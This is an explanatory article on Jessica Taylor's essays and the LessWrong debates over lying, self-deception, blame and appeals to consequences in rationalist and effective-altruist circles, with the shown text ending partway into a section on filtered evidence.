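# Jessica Taylor on honesty, incentives and discourse norms among rationalists and effective altruists

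## Who Jessica Taylor is and which communities she criticises

Jessica Taylor is a researcher in AI and decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose) who also writes about how groups come to believe and repeat falsehoods. From 2015 to 2017 she worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of advanced AI. Since 2018 she has argued, in essays addressed largely to people around MIRI, that communities devoted to clear thinking reward convenient falsehoods and discourage anyone from pointing them out. Members of those communities replied at length, disagreeing with her about when a false statement amounts to deception and whether a person may object to a true statement because saying it does harm. Some of the sharpest exchanges concerned beliefs about AI.

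Taylor studied computer science at Stanford up to a master's degree. She recalls in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that she then had two offers, one from Google for machine learning research and one from MIRI at lower pay. She chose MIRI because she thought AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, was probably much more important than anything she would do at Google. She was also drawn to the colleagues, who organised their conversations and even their life decisions around a body of essays whose ideas she had partly reached on her own.

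She counts reflective oracles and logical induction among her best research from those years. A reflective oracle is an idealised source of answers about what randomised programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. It lets theorists model agents who reason about one another without running into contradiction. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It is designed so that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money against those probabilities while risking only a limited amount.

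After leaving MIRI, Taylor published on her blog, Unstable Ontology, and on LessWrong, the online forum where most of the arguments about her essays took place. She lists social epistemology, the study of how groups arrive at knowledge, among her subjects in her LessWrong profile, along with decision theory and the foundations of mathematics. Her posts from December 2023 to early 2025 are mostly about logic, philosophy and AI forecasts, so her criticism of her old circle is one part of a larger and more technical body of work.

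### The communities around LessWrong

LessWrong grew out of the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote hundreds of short essays, known as the Sequences, on probability, the mind, AI and how thinking goes wrong. Many first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and LessWrong opened in 2009 as a home for the essays and their readers. Those readers became the rationalist community, a group of people who try to reason better, many of whom also worry about risks from AI. By rationality they mean forming accurate beliefs and acting well on them, not suppressing emotion. The main obstacle they try to overcome is cognitive bias, a systematic slant in judgement that more data often fails to correct because it also affects how people weigh the data.

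Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the most effective ways of doing good. A writer in the American magazine The New Atlantis describes it as the philosophy of people who believe that more good is better than less and that there should be some way to measure it. Some of its members give to cheap health programmes in poor countries, and others work to prevent catastrophes, including those from AI. GiveWell assesses charities and publishes estimates of what it costs them to save a life. The Open Philanthropy Project, which grew out of GiveWell, advised Good Ventures, a foundation with billions of dollars to give away.

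*2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, by Nate Soares and other MIRI staff, describes MIRI's aim as clearing up enough "fundamental confusions around alignment and intelligence" for humanity to think clearly about the technical risks before AI could cause a catastrophe. During Taylor's time there, much of this work was mathematics. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which grew out of MIRI in 2012, ran workshops that taught techniques for reasoning and for changing one's mental habits.

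In Berkeley, the LessWrong forum, the effective altruism movement, and the organisations MIRI and CFAR were close to being one social world. Taylor met many of her friends through LessWrong and MIRI, and she remembers people at MIRI and at effective altruist organisations using CFAR's techniques on themselves and each other. One MIRI employee said the job included interviewing engineers, teaching at workshops on AI risk, and leading a group of effective altruists on a five-day tour of meetups for readers of the blog Slate Star Codex. Its author, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, later became one of Taylor's critics.

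People already disagreed in 2019 about whether such closeness was healthy. In the comments under Ben Hoffman's *Drowning children are rare* (2019), one reader noted that CFAR, MIRI and LessWrong shared an office, as did GiveWell, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The reader defended this by comparing it to Bell Labs, the American research laboratory where scientists from different fields met by chance and traded ideas. Another commenter replied that Bell Labs worked on technical problems, and that housing groups with conflicting interests together creates more opportunity for corruption than for collaboration. Both can be right about different pairs of groups, since mathematicians benefit from sitting near each other but an evaluator who sits beside a funder has a reason to skew the evaluation.

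The overlap also makes it harder to tell whom a criticism is about. Taylor acknowledges that CFAR had no clear boundary, because different people came to different events and many conversations included people who did not work there. An observation about "the community" may therefore apply to a dozen people in Berkeley but not to most readers of the forum, let alone effective altruists in other countries.

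### Rules the community already professed

Taylor holds these communities to standards that Yudkowsky set out in the Sequences, rather than attacking them from outside as a sceptic about rationality or about measuring charity.

One of these is the Litany of Tarski, a short text for people to repeat when they feel drawn towards a comfortable belief. Yudkowsky named it after the logician Alfred Tarski, who analysed truth through sentences of the form "'snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". In the usual version, the speaker faces a closed box. If the box contains a diamond, the speaker wants to believe that it does; if it doesn't, the speaker wants to believe that it doesn't. The litany ends, "Let me not become attached to beliefs I may not want." People can replace the diamond with any other claim, such as that their favourite charity works or that their colleagues are honest.

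Yudkowsky also warned against treating arguments as soldiers. People who do this defend every argument for their own side and attack every argument for the other, whether or not it is valid, because admitting that an opponent has made a sound point feels like betraying an ally.

Yudkowsky illustrates his rule about the "bottom line" with a story about two sealed boxes up for auction, one of which holds a diamond. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer, who writes "therefore box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page and then fills the space above with reasons. However good the reasons are, they cannot change the odds that the last line is true, because the arguer would have written the same line wherever the diamond was. Only the way the conclusion was chosen matters, and the arguer was paid to choose this one. Yudkowsky advises people to base their conclusions on the evidence,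 and to be suspicious of their own reasons when they first chose the conclusion on some other basis.

Taylor assumes that her readers accept all this. She opens *Dialogue on Appeals to Consequences* (2019) by calling herself "exasperated that this is even up for debate", and the character who speaks for her position appeals to a "goal of reaching the truth together". In the 2021 essay she describes people who try to make others doubt their own accounts and "agree with their bottom line". She relies on her readers' agreement more directly elsewhere in that essay. Someone in the community had told her that, to doubt that human-level AI was coming soon, she must think herself better than Yudkowsky at judging how to reason. She added a note that Yudkowsky himself, and "Sequences-type thinking", would reject that way of settling a question. She also calls him a philosopher of world-historical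 significance and says she does not regret choosing MIRI.

Jeff Kaufman, a long-time effective altruist, thought the dialogue's central example was misleading but accepted the standard Taylor was applying. He wrote in a comment on the dialogue that effective altruism is an attempt to find out how to do the most good, and that nobody can do this while negative information about organisations is off limits.

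An appeal to shared rules has a weak point, though, because the Litany of Tarski and the bottom-line rule are about what a person should believe, while Taylor's complaints are very often about what people say or stop others from saying. Someone can want true beliefs for themselves and still think that some truths should stay out of the newspapers. Another reader of the dialogue, who recommended reciting the litany in many such discussions, wanted the participants to establish first whether they were talking about private belief or publication.

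The warning against treating arguments as soldiers ran into the same difficulty. One commenter held that arguments have to be soldiers in public, because other people treat them that way and real policies depend on the result, so people need private spaces to think freely. The reply was that private thinking depends on public information. Someone who uses an encyclopedia to work out which cause deserves support will get the wrong answer if the people who wrote it were fighting for a side. That reply shows that a community cannot confine honest thinking to private spaces and leave public discussion to propagandists, though it does not prove that every truth should be public.

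### Earlier accounts of lying and self-deception

Two lines of thought from the same circle led up to Taylor's essays. One is about what happens after somebody decides to protect a falsehood, and the other is about why people adopt falsehoods about themselves.

The first is in Yudkowsky's *Dark Side Epistemology*, from October 2008 (epistemology is the theory of knowledge). Yudkowsky observes that facts are connected, so a lie about one tends to clash with others. To maintain that a designer made human beings, a creationist must misdescribe the retina and the brain, or else misdescribe evolution, the general law that links such facts. To defend the false law, the creationist must then misdescribe science, for instance what scientists mean by "theory" or by not being absolutely certain. The falsehood has spread from particular facts to general laws, and then to the rules of reasoning.

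Self-deception works the same way. Yudkowsky imagines a man who believes there is a dragon in his garage. When a friend asks for evidence, the man replies that beliefs about dragons don't need any. The friend explains that a map drawn without looking at the city will almost certainly be wrong, and the man answers that "almost certainly" leaves him a chance. With each reply, he protects his belief by rejecting a rule of reasoning that he needs everywhere else. Yudkowsky suspects that some popular maxims about thinking, such as "Everyone has a right to their own opinion," began as defences of this kind. A later summary on LessWrong makes the stronger claim that "lots of" common ideas about how to learn things came from people trying to persuade others of something false.

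Yudkowsky supports this with illustrations rather than a survey of actual lies, and one of the illustrations was wrong. He supposed that a geologist could catch someone who picked up a pebble in a driveway and claimed to have found it on a beach. A geologist wrote in to say that most driveway pebbles come from beaches, so the lie would go unnoticed. Some falsehoods, like this one, are isolated enough to do little further damage. The process he describes happens only when a belief has many connections, its owner refuses to give it up, and other people keep asking about it. A charity's claim about its own results, or an institute's claim about when AI will arrive, meets at least the first condition, since donations and careers depend on it.

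He also thought that most people who repeat bad rules of reasoning are "more duped than duplicitous", and that one must refute a proposition on its merits, "not by accusing its inventor of bad intentions". This caution is relevant to Taylor's later writing.

The other line of thought explains why an honest person might come to believe a convenient falsehood. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that self-deception helps people deceive others. Lying takes mental effort, which can show in longer pauses, a higher voice and stiffer gestures, according to Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves*. Someone who believes the falsehood has nothing to hide, so they show fewer of these signs.

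Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had worked with Taylor on reflective oracles, applied the idea to everyday reasoning in *If we can't lie to others, we will lie to ourselves* (2016). He argued that many apparent biases result from a strong desire to look good combined with a limited ability to lie. Both are necessary, because a perfect liar could say flattering things in public while keeping accurate beliefs in private, and a person indifferent to reputation would have no motive to say them. For everyone else, the easiest way to make a flattering claim convincingly is to believe it. Christiano concluded that conscious beliefs are not even mostly tuned to reality, and that people who accept this ought to change how they reason.

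Hanson reached a similar position with the writer Kevin Simler in *The Elephant in the Brain*, whose title refers to the selfish motives that people prefer not to notice. In a review of the book, Jake Seliger (2018) gives the example that an artist who said the work was meant to attract mates would impress nobody, so artists sincerely give other reasons. Taylor cites the book in her 2019 essay on AI forecasts for the claim that deception hidden from conscious attention is pervasive.

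The mechanism alone does not justify the word "pervasive". *You must not fool yourself, and you are the easiest person to fool*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts the mechanism as very well established but treats its prevalence in society as an open question. A general tendency also doesn't show that a particular person has given in to it. Showing that a charity's director or an AI researcher is self-deceived requires evidence that the incentive shaped their conclusion, not just that it existed.

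### Hoffman's parallel criticism, and the essays

Ben Hoffman, a former GiveWell employee, made a related case about effective altruist institutions over the same years. His best-known argument starts from the roughly 10 million people a year who die of infectious, maternal, neonatal and nutritional diseases. If donors could prevent all of those deaths for $5,000 each, it would cost $50 billion, which he thought the Gates Foundation alone could cover. He reasoned that either the great foundations are hoarding money while millions die, or the low figures for the cost of saving a life greatly exaggerate what further donations can do. He noted that GiveWell had advised Good Ventures not to fund its top charities fully, and concluded that donors should read the figures as "marketing copy".

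Commenters suggested explanations that Hoffman had not ruled out. GiveWell's staff may have expected to find better uses for the money later, or may have wanted to keep charities from depending on a single donor. Hoffman found the second reason inconsistent with how closely GiveWell and its main funder already worked together. One commenter replied that people can sincerely believe a bad reason, which makes them mistaken rather than manipulative. In *The humility argument for honesty*, Hoffman also cited Open Philanthropy's failure to spend its 2016 budget, which it had set at 5 per cent of available capital, as an example of what happens when people try to control more than they can manage well.

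Taylor cites his criticism in her 2021 essay and recalls that much of the discussion around it never reached the internet because people worried about public relations. Others on LessWrong treated the two as allies. One participant, who had spent about twenty hours in discussion with them and their friends, thought both were too quick to attribute disagreements to political motives when the other side might just have a different picture of the world.

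Hoffman criticised institutions by name, using their published figures, while Taylor often wrote fiction about invented ones. When a reader shared her first major dialogue on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the title *[Link] Act of Charity*, one commenter read it twice and was still unsure whether it had much to do with effective altruism or only with the rest of the charity world.

The main essays, in order of publication, are:

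- **2018:** *Act of Charity*, a dialogue between a passer-by and a charity worker about lying and self-deception.
- **July 2019:** *The AI Timelines Scam*, on the pressures that favour predictions of early human-level AI. Milan Griffes (2019) shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 11 July.
- **July 2019:** *Dialogue on Appeals to Consequences*, on objecting to a statement because of the harm it may do. Kaufman's reply, *Appeals to Consequences* (2019), followed on 19 July.
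- **October 2021:** *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, a first-person account that includes secrecy about research.

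## Self-deception, lying and blame

In *Act of Charity*, a man named Carl stops at a stall collecting money for food in Africa because one corner of its poster reads "IT IS ALL AN ACT. ASK FOR DETAILS." When he asks, the charity worker confirms the poster's claim that global warming will hurt African food production, but explains that this is a slow problem that calls for gradual changes in how and where people farm. The charity presents it as an emergency because emergencies make people feel they have to give. It does hand out cows, mostly because people expect that of such charities. It kept doing so even after its staff concluded that the gifts probably do more harm than good, because free cows leave local people less reason to raise cattle.

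### Why donors reward the wrong charity

Carl tells the worker to die in a fire. The worker asks what he thinks of another charity, a couple of blocks away, that filters water. Carl supposes that its poster is more accurate and, when pressed, says it is "still plausible" that the charity does some good. The worker objects that he is talking about plausibility when he should be talking about probability. Here, a claim is plausible if nobody can disprove it from what the charity shows the public, and probable if the evidence favours it. Carl has never looked for evidence about either charity. He knows only that the worker at one of them confessed, which should have lowered his opinion of both.

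The worker concludes that Carl's moral outrage "optimizes against [his] own information". When donors give to charities whose stories go unchallenged and turn on the one that admits the truth, they teach every charity to keep quiet. They also teach charities to avoid learning the truth, since a charity that never does the calculation about the cows has nothing to hide.

This reasoning holds for donors who never check. If somebody does check, a charity that conceals its failures risks exposure, and anger at a confessed fraud does less damage because staying silent is also risky. The worker answers that the organisations that evaluate charities have largely become scams too, for the same reasons. Much of the argument depends on this claim, and the only support for it in the dialogue is the word of the worker, who has admitted to lying.

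A reader asked Taylor whether she meant that GiveWell was a scam. She answered that her main point was about evaluators in general, which face the same pressures as charities and so should be expected to turn out the same way. She said she did believe it of GiveWell, though no more than of most organisations in the area, and did not want this treated as a public accusation. Her grounds were her prior expectations, some private information, and an argument that aid makes communities dependent. A commenter who followed up the private information found that the first part was a rumour, which the person it concerned denied. The rest was a list of people to talk to and some public blog posts.

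The argument about dependence could at least be examined. Taylor pointed to a video about an African mosquito net maker, with ten employees and an output of about 500 nets a week, that free nets would drive out of business. Her critic replied that a few lost jobs matter little compared with saving people from malaria. He also asked why the firm had not expanded if it could not meet demand, and suspected that people could not afford its nets. Taylor said the relevant number was how many nets local firms would make without aid, but neither of them had it. Her general argument gave a reason to investigate GiveWell but could not replace the investigation.

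### Self-deception as a strategy

Carl next tries to distinguish people who do wrong through self-deception from people who do wrong knowingly. The worker agrees that the difference is big but says that the second kind is "much less bad". The worker argues that clear beliefs are better than muddled ones, other things being equal, and that the self-deceived charity director gets more credit only because the director destroyed information, which made the director's story harder to disprove.

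Carl asks whether this means that people choose to deceive themselves. The worker says yes, and describes the brain as running something like an algorithm that works out when self-deception will be beneficial. The worker recommends taking the "intentional stance" towards it, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting something's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Carl protests that he has no control over the process. The worker agrees that he has no conscious control, but says he can still notice which pressures reward him for believing something convenient, and change his situation to weaken them. For instance, a researcher whose salary depends on one answer could arrange to be paid regardless of the answer.

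The model makes the testable prediction that self-deception should be more common where it is more rewarding. A commenter on the dialogue thought its split between conscious and unconscious was too sharp. Many mental processes can be inspected, but inspecting them is tiring, so a busy person may miss a motive they could have found with a little effort. This supports the worker's case, because it means people can do more about their own self-deception.

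The ranking of wrongdoers is harder to defend. One argument for it is that deliberate liars still have an accurate picture of the world to return to when lying stops being useful, while self-deceived people have lost theirs and may also have damaged their general standards of evidence, as Yudkowsky warned in 2008. One reader singled out this passage as very important for that reason. But the worker's accurate beliefs help the recipients only if somebody acts on them. The worker knows that the cows are probably harmful, and the charity still hands them out, exactly as a self-deceived charity would.

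The dialogue also conflates being honest with oneself and confessing to others, which usually don't go together. The worker does both, but only the confession gives Carl any information. An ordinary fraudster who isn't self-deceived hides the facts, and understanding them accurately can make them easier to hide. So the worker has shown that donors should treat confession more gently than they do, but not that deliberate deception is generally less bad than self-deception. Carl knows everything by the end of the story, but the pressure to give still works on him and he hands over ten dollars.

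In a later review of her own dialogue, Taylor wrote that some readers thought she agreed with the worker entirely, and she mostly did. When she wrote the dialogue, she thought none of the worker's statements were outright false, though she considered some of them possible but not very probable. In the review, she singled out the claim that everyone cares more about themselves and their friends as possibly false or incomplete, because it assumed too much self-interest. She also said that the dialogue form helped her because she did not have to commit to defending every line, and helped readers because nobody felt accused. These advantages disappeared in 2019, when she applied the same ideas in her own voice to people who forecast when AI would arrive, and put the word "scam" in the title.

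### What counts as a lie

Scott Alexander objected to that vocabulary in his essay *Against Lie Inflation*. He and Taylor largely agreed about human psychology but disagreed about how broadly to use the word "lie". As he later put it, people have two short labels, "lie" and "not a lie", for three situations: deliberate deception, unconscious deception and complete honesty. He wanted to reserve "lie" for deliberate deception, while Taylor wanted it to cover unconscious deception too.

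Alexander's first reason was that most people already use the word his way, and departing from ordinary usage can cause honest misunderstanding. It also makes equivocation easier. If somebody redefined "murderer" to include people who drink Coke, they could call Alice a murderer in the new sense, then conclude that she deserves punishment because murderers in the old sense do. "Liar" can be misused in the same way, because people who hear it will picture someone who knew the truth. Alexander also thought the wider use would make people angrier with one another. He saw no stable place to draw the line, since almost everyone's opinions are biased a little towards what they want, and a definition that included every such case would make everyone a liar. He added that the community already had the word "bias" for unconscious distortion, and a blog about overcoming it.

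Taylor answered that ordinary usage did not settle the matter, because popular language can preserve popular confusions. She essentially shared the view in Hoffman's *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling* that people can have intentions they are unaware of, so someone may lie intentionally without knowing it. She also pointed out that Alexander had used the phrase "strategic equivocation" about people whose conscious intentions he could not see. He replied that he meant it as biologists do when they say that a short-lived animal has a reproductive strategy, without supposing that the animal intends anything.

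That reply points to a gap in the argument from the charity worker's model. A mental process can follow incentives as if it had a purpose without the person intending it, so the fact that self-deception responds to rewards does not show that it is intentional. *On intentionality*, a later LessWrong essay on Taylor's side, tries to answer this with the example of someone who picks a trunk because it is shiny and then gives other reasons, without noticing what really decided the choice. The essay argues that because people can sometimes discover such motives by introspection, the motives must have existed before anyone noticed them. This argument works better for motives that people can find by introspection than for a bias they could not find after an honest search.

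One commenter sorted the cases more finely, using a person who is running late:

- The person invents a meeting as an excuse and knows it to be false.
- The person says "ten minutes" without thinking, but would say "twenty" at once if a friend asked in private.
- The person sincerely expects to take ten minutes, and would find on a careful look that wishful thinking had shaped the estimate.
- The person made a careful estimate that happened to be wrong.

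The commenter thought most people would count the first two as lies, but not the last two. If so, ordinary usage is a little wider than "conscious intent to deceive" but narrower than Taylor's. The dispute is about sincere but wishful estimates. The commenter took Taylor to be accusing AI forecasters of making these, and thought most of them had made honest estimates.

Zack Davis, another LessWrong writer, objected to Alexander's argument for a different reason. He was inclined to say "motivated" or "misleading" and disapproved of "lie" or "fraud" where intent was hard to establish, so his choice of words was fairly close to Alexander's. But he rejected choosing a definition by whether it would make people angry. He argued that words are part of a shared map of the world, and that people who redraw the map to produce pleasant effects can no longer use it to find their way.

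Alexander replied that there is nothing wrong with choosing definitions by their effects. If a programming language requires a semicolon at the end of every line, and many users will forget it and crash their programs, that is a good reason to drop the requirement, even though no fact about the world makes semicolons wrong. People also build ordinary language for a purpose, he argued, and facts about the world don't settle many of its details. He wrote that a vocabulary should "fail gracefully", so that speakers' ordinary mistakes don't end in disaster.

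Davis accepted the semicolon example and tried to distinguish it from the reasoning he opposed, using the word "danger" as an illustration. He argued that no theory fixes how risky something must be to count as a danger, so people may set the threshold where it suits them. But they should not withhold the word because it would frighten people, since losing the word for a risk makes nobody safer. He added that if everyone makes the shared map slightly less accurate to help a favourite cause, the map fills up with falsehoods, and that "make it accurate" is the one rule people with different causes can all agree on. A commenter was unpersuaded and asked why people could not weigh accuracy against other effects case by case, as they do with every other decision. Davis answered that most people are too irrational to do this reliably.

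Much of the disagreement disappears when Alexander's reasons are considered separately. His points about ordinary usage, equivocation and the missing boundary all concern whether listeners will form true beliefs, so Davis could accept all of them under his own rule. Only the point about anger is a reason to choose a description for an effect unrelated to its accuracy. Alexander's case is still strong without it, because people who hear "liar" and imagine conscious fraud have formed a false belief.

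A narrow definition of lying has a drawback too, because a community that polices only lies in that sense will leave a great deal of misleading speech alone. Both men's later writing illustrates this. In *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media*, Alexander discusses a Fox News story about Senator Rand Paul's claim of statistical fraud in the 2020 American election. He counts it among the most deceptive stories he could find, but points out that the headline was technically true, since Paul did make the claim. In *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, Davis considers people who say that "everybody knows" something in order to silence anyone who would explain it to those who don't. He felt odd calling this a lie, though it misleads.

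### Blame without conscious intent

The definition mattered to Taylor because, she wrote, a community that discourages conscious deception more than unconscious deception ends up with "rule by unconscious intent". People who conveniently forget things, or who avoid looking at their own motives, become the only ones who can deceive without blame. She imagined a seller telling a judge that he had enough information to know his chemical would not cure a customer's disease, but was not conscious of this at the moment of sale. She thought no serious court would accept this excuse.

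Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor known for his work on decision theory, pointed out that a community can blame people less for self-deception than for deliberate deception and still hold them responsible for it. Taylor conceded that she had been imprecise and changed her premise to "when only conscious intent is blamed". The change makes the argument valid but narrower, because it no longer applies to communities that blame both kinds of deception but unequally, as most probably do.

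Wei Dai also gave four reasons for blaming deliberate deception more. Taylor answered each of them:

| Wei Dai's reason | Taylor's answer |
|---|---|
| Conscious deceivers can put more thought into a lie, so they can do more damage. | True. |
| They have decided that lying is acceptable, so they need a stronger deterrent. Someone who deceives unconsciously may need only a private word. | Generally false. People who stop one unconscious lie nearly always continue with others, while a conscious liar can simply stop when challenged. |
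| Conscious lies are harder to detect, and the economics of punishment favours heavier penalties for offences that are hard to detect. | Generally false. Conscious liars often look nervous or answer slowly, and people who believe their own story do not. |
| Unconscious deception is hard to tell from honest error, so punishing it will wrong innocent people and turn them against the rule. | Beside the point, because no system of justice can locate the line between conscious and unconscious in the first place. |

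Her answer about detection agrees with Trivers's theory of self-deception. If she is right, the economic principle favours her side, because unconscious deception is harder to catch than deliberate deception. Her answer about honest error is weaker. Investigators can sometimes prove deliberate deception with a message in which the speaker admits the truth to a colleague, but unconscious deception leaves no such message. They would have to show that a wish biased the speaker's judgement, and a careless reasoner without that wish might have reached the same conclusion. Another commenter observed that deliberate liars can also disguise their lies as mistakes, which makes the lies harder to identify but doesn't make it easier to clear the innocent.

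The law gives each side some support. Commenters supplied the phrase that Taylor's imaginary judge would need, that the seller "knew or should have known". One who had been to law school said that in many American jurisdictions, reckless indifference to the truth is enough for criminal fraud. The federal False Claims Act covers "deliberate ignorance", and New York's Martin Act lets the state pursue many securities frauds, though not felonies, without proving intent. So a person can be liable without consciously knowing the truth, as Taylor said. But the law also grades states of mind. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, has four culpable ones. *When Does Knowledge Become Intent?*, a study of how people judge wrongdoers, lists them as "purposely", "knowingly", "recklessly" and "negligently". This grading is closer to Wei Dai's position that a community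 can blame deliberate deception more than other deception and still blame both.

Under a "should have known" standard, nobody has to establish what went on in anyone's unconscious mind, either. A court can ask what information the seller had and what a reasonable seller would have done with it. One participant proposed that the community likewise ask whether someone was demonstrably negligent about the truth, instead of arguing over whether they had lied or rationalised. He acknowledged that this would take work, because the law has specific rules about what people must know and LessWrong had none. Someone else objected that motives still matter, because leaders should treat someone working against them differently from someone who is biased but willing to learn.

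When a reader feared that her approach would lead to public shaming and witch-hunts, Taylor answered that she opposed shaming and strongly favoured forgiveness. She thought deception had become so widespread that the threat of punishment mainly gave people a reason to extend their cover-ups. She wanted a full account of what had happened, without punishment, on the model of truth and reconciliation. This partly answers Wei Dai's worry about punishing the innocent. But a public finding of deception damages a person's reputation even if nobody intends it as a penalty, and words such as "lie" and "scam" add to the damage.

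### Diagnosing motives in public

Wei Dai had tried Taylor's proposal on her. He suggested that an unconscious wish to win might have led her to confuse less blame with no blame. He added that he would not normally say this in public, and asked whether she wanted a norm of saying such things publicly. She said she did, and that he was probably right about her.

Another participant found this startling. He did sometimes tell close friends that they seemed to be rationalising, but only in private and where there was mutual trust. In public, he argued, it can be an aggressive move that puts the other person at a disadvantage whether or not their argument is sound, and it favours whoever is more charismatic or better at pointing out biases. It also tends to achieve little, since the accused person can only reply that they still think they are right. In *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling*,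 Hoffman answered a similar concern from Nate Soares of MIRI, who regarded the expectation of good intentions as a valuable public good that people destroy when they attack one another's motives.

Taylor answered that "you're rationalizing" is not an argument without evidence, so listeners should give a bare accusation no weight. But she argued that mental states help cause what people do, and that a community that refuses to discuss them cannot understand someone with a pattern of doing harm. People can also suggest rationalization gently, as she thought Wei Dai had by saying that the motive was probably unconscious.

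In a less gentle example from the same discussion, Davis, frustrated with Alexander's semicolon argument, accused him of "motivatedly" playing dumb. Alexander denied it and said the accusation was further evidence that people should not build into their language a claim to be good at detecting "other people's secret motivations". The two then talked, and Davis reported that the conversation had gone well and that he needed to explain his distinction more fully. The accusation had added nothing to the argument about definitions, which moved forward only when they discussed what they each meant. One quarrel is weak evidence about a norm, but a norm for a whole forum has to work for people less experienced at this kind of discussion than Davis and Alexander.

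Taylor had already described why such exchanges go badly in *Self-consciousness wants to make everything about itself*, published on 3 July 2019. One person says that something is harmful, another hears an accusation of being a bad person, and the conversation turns to whether they are one. In her main example, a case study, a woman named Anita raised the needs of students from racial minorities with an office that was failing to support them. Susan, who worked there, cried and listed her good deeds. The meeting was spent consoling her, and she later complained to Anita's supervisors. Nobody dealt with the students' needs. Taylor's remedy was to give up on being a good person, since hardly anyone meets the standard people have in mind, and to try to improve things around oneself. People have less reason to block bad news when they aren't trying to appear blameless.

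Richard Kennaway, a commenter, objected that the Calvinist doctrine of total depravity, which Taylor had borrowed, leaves people no way to improve by their own efforts. Taylor replied that Calvinists do believe in ethical improvement and claim only that nobody reaches a certain standard. Another reader argued that people who accept that they are irredeemably evil have no reason to trust their own judgement of what would make things better.

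In the essay, Taylor also breaks the rule about evidence that she stated later that year. She wrote that people who criticise an argument's tone are "practically always in bad faith" and want to protect their self-image, but she offered no evidence about such people. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, countered with the example of a stranger who had walked up to him at an event, sworn at him and told his friends that he was a horrible person. Complaining about tone in such a case protects people from intimidation. Taylor agreed that enforcing norms of tone is sometimes justified and tried to separate this from the "tone arguments" she had meant, but withdrew the terms when Wei Dai questioned them. Someone else offered an innocent explanation for defensive replies in general. People who hear their conduct called bad may sincerely disagree, and may object so that the criticism does not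 become a precedent, though to an observer this looks much like protecting a self-image.

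## Objecting to a true statement because it may do harm

In *Dialogue on Appeals to Consequences*, Carter and Quinn discuss a charity called People Against Drowning Puppies. The charity reports that it spent $1.2 million last year and saved 2,170 puppies, or $553 a puppy. Carter has checked with some former employees, and if they are right, it saved only 138, at about $8,700 each. Quinn interrupts him, saying, "Regardless of whether that's true, it's bad to say that."

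Quinn reasons that the charity is good and should get more donations, that Carter's figure will cost it donations, and that Carter is therefore causing puppies to drown. Carter calls this an appeal to consequences, which is a fallacy in logic because the bad effects of a claim don't make it false. But Quinn is arguing only that Carter shouldn't state the figure, not that it is false. Carter judges his own actions by their consequences, so he can't dismiss Quinn's objection on logical grounds alone.

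### Carter's case

Carter complains that Quinn has changed the subject to a harder one. They were discussing how many puppies the charity saved, which they could check. Now they are discussing all the possible effects of telling the public, including what donors learn about charities and where else their money would go. Carter admits that he can't fully refute Quinn, and Quinn declares that he will win by default. One commenter on the dialogue recognised this as winning by attrition, where one side makes the other spend more effort on each truth until the other gives up.

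Quinn's argument is also circular. When Carter asks why he thinks the charity is good, Quinn says that the people there seem nice and hardworking. Carter answers that a charity that claims to have saved 2,170 puppies when it saved 138 has a problem with honesty. Quinn replies that it is bad to say so, which is the claim he was supposed to prove. He later makes a better argument, which isn't circular, that the charity is "pretty good" value even at Carter's figure. Carter answers that false figures draw money away from more honest charities and make the whole field worse at finding out what works.

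Carter then appeals to Quinn's own interests. If everyone were as willing as Quinn to mislead people for a good cause, newspapers, schools and history books would be full of convenient stories. Quinn's beliefs that the charity is good and that silence helps puppies might be among them. This should worry even somebody who cares only about puppies, though how much depends on how many other people behave like Quinn.

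Quinn asks what to do about real harms, such as violations of privacy. Carter answers that a community can weigh the consequences in advance and put some topics off limits, such as other people's sex lives unless they consent. Anyone who objects to a disclosure can then point to the rule instead of having to prove mid-conversation that it would do harm. People may also choose to keep quiet. Taylor does not require anyone to say every true thing, and Carter thinks that trying to do so is probably a bad idea for a lot of people. Taylor objects to people using a prediction of harm to stop somebody else from speaking.

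One reader found Carter inconsistent because he judges rules by whether they reveal the truth, yet excuses people from total candour because it would be bad for them. The reader added that courts exclude illegally obtained evidence even when it is true, since police would otherwise commit small crimes to prove big ones. The court rule fits Taylor's scheme well, because judges don't make it up each time a fact is unwelcome. But the inconsistency is real, because whoever writes the rules must still decide how much truth to give up to prevent how much harm. Another commenter noted that this requires predictions about particular cases, and thought people should object to bad predictions rather than to the wish to predict.

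### Whether the speaker owes an answer

Carter wants to "outlaw" appeals to consequences. A critic took this to mean a ban on mentioning consequences at all. Taylor explained that she meant it in the sense that chess outlaws taking the opponent's king off the board by hand. People can do it, but it doesn't count as a move. Someone who thinks a remark is harmful may say so and propose discussing the harm instead. The speaker may agree or carry on with the original topic.

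The critic was not convinced that the rule was necessary. If people mistake "it's bad to say X" for evidence against X, the critic argued, someone can explain the error to them. Speakers who don't want the argument could reply with a standard sentence saying that they have considered the harm and will continue. And if the question is postponed, the harm may have happened by the time anyone discusses it. Taylor answered that this would make silencing people "way too easy". Both would let the objector object and the speaker continue, but they disagreed over whether the speaker has to weigh the objection first. Taylor's rule is more attractive the more often people use such objections as a tactic.

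A dispute in her own comment section tested the rule. A commenter complained that she and Hoffman treated every disagreement with their accusations against effective altruist organisations as a refusal to hear the truth. Taylor called this off-topic, because the dialogue was fictional and made a general point. Another reader thought it disingenuous to exclude the real disputes that the puppy charity obviously resembled, and Taylor conceded that a less political example would have caused less confusion. Her rule still requires somebody to decide what the topic is, and speakers as well as objectors can abuse that power.

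### How true reports mislead

Taylor's warning about a world full of convenient stories applies even if no one states a falsehood. Davis showed why in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, an essay about filtered evidence, where someone chooses which parts of the evidence an audience sees.

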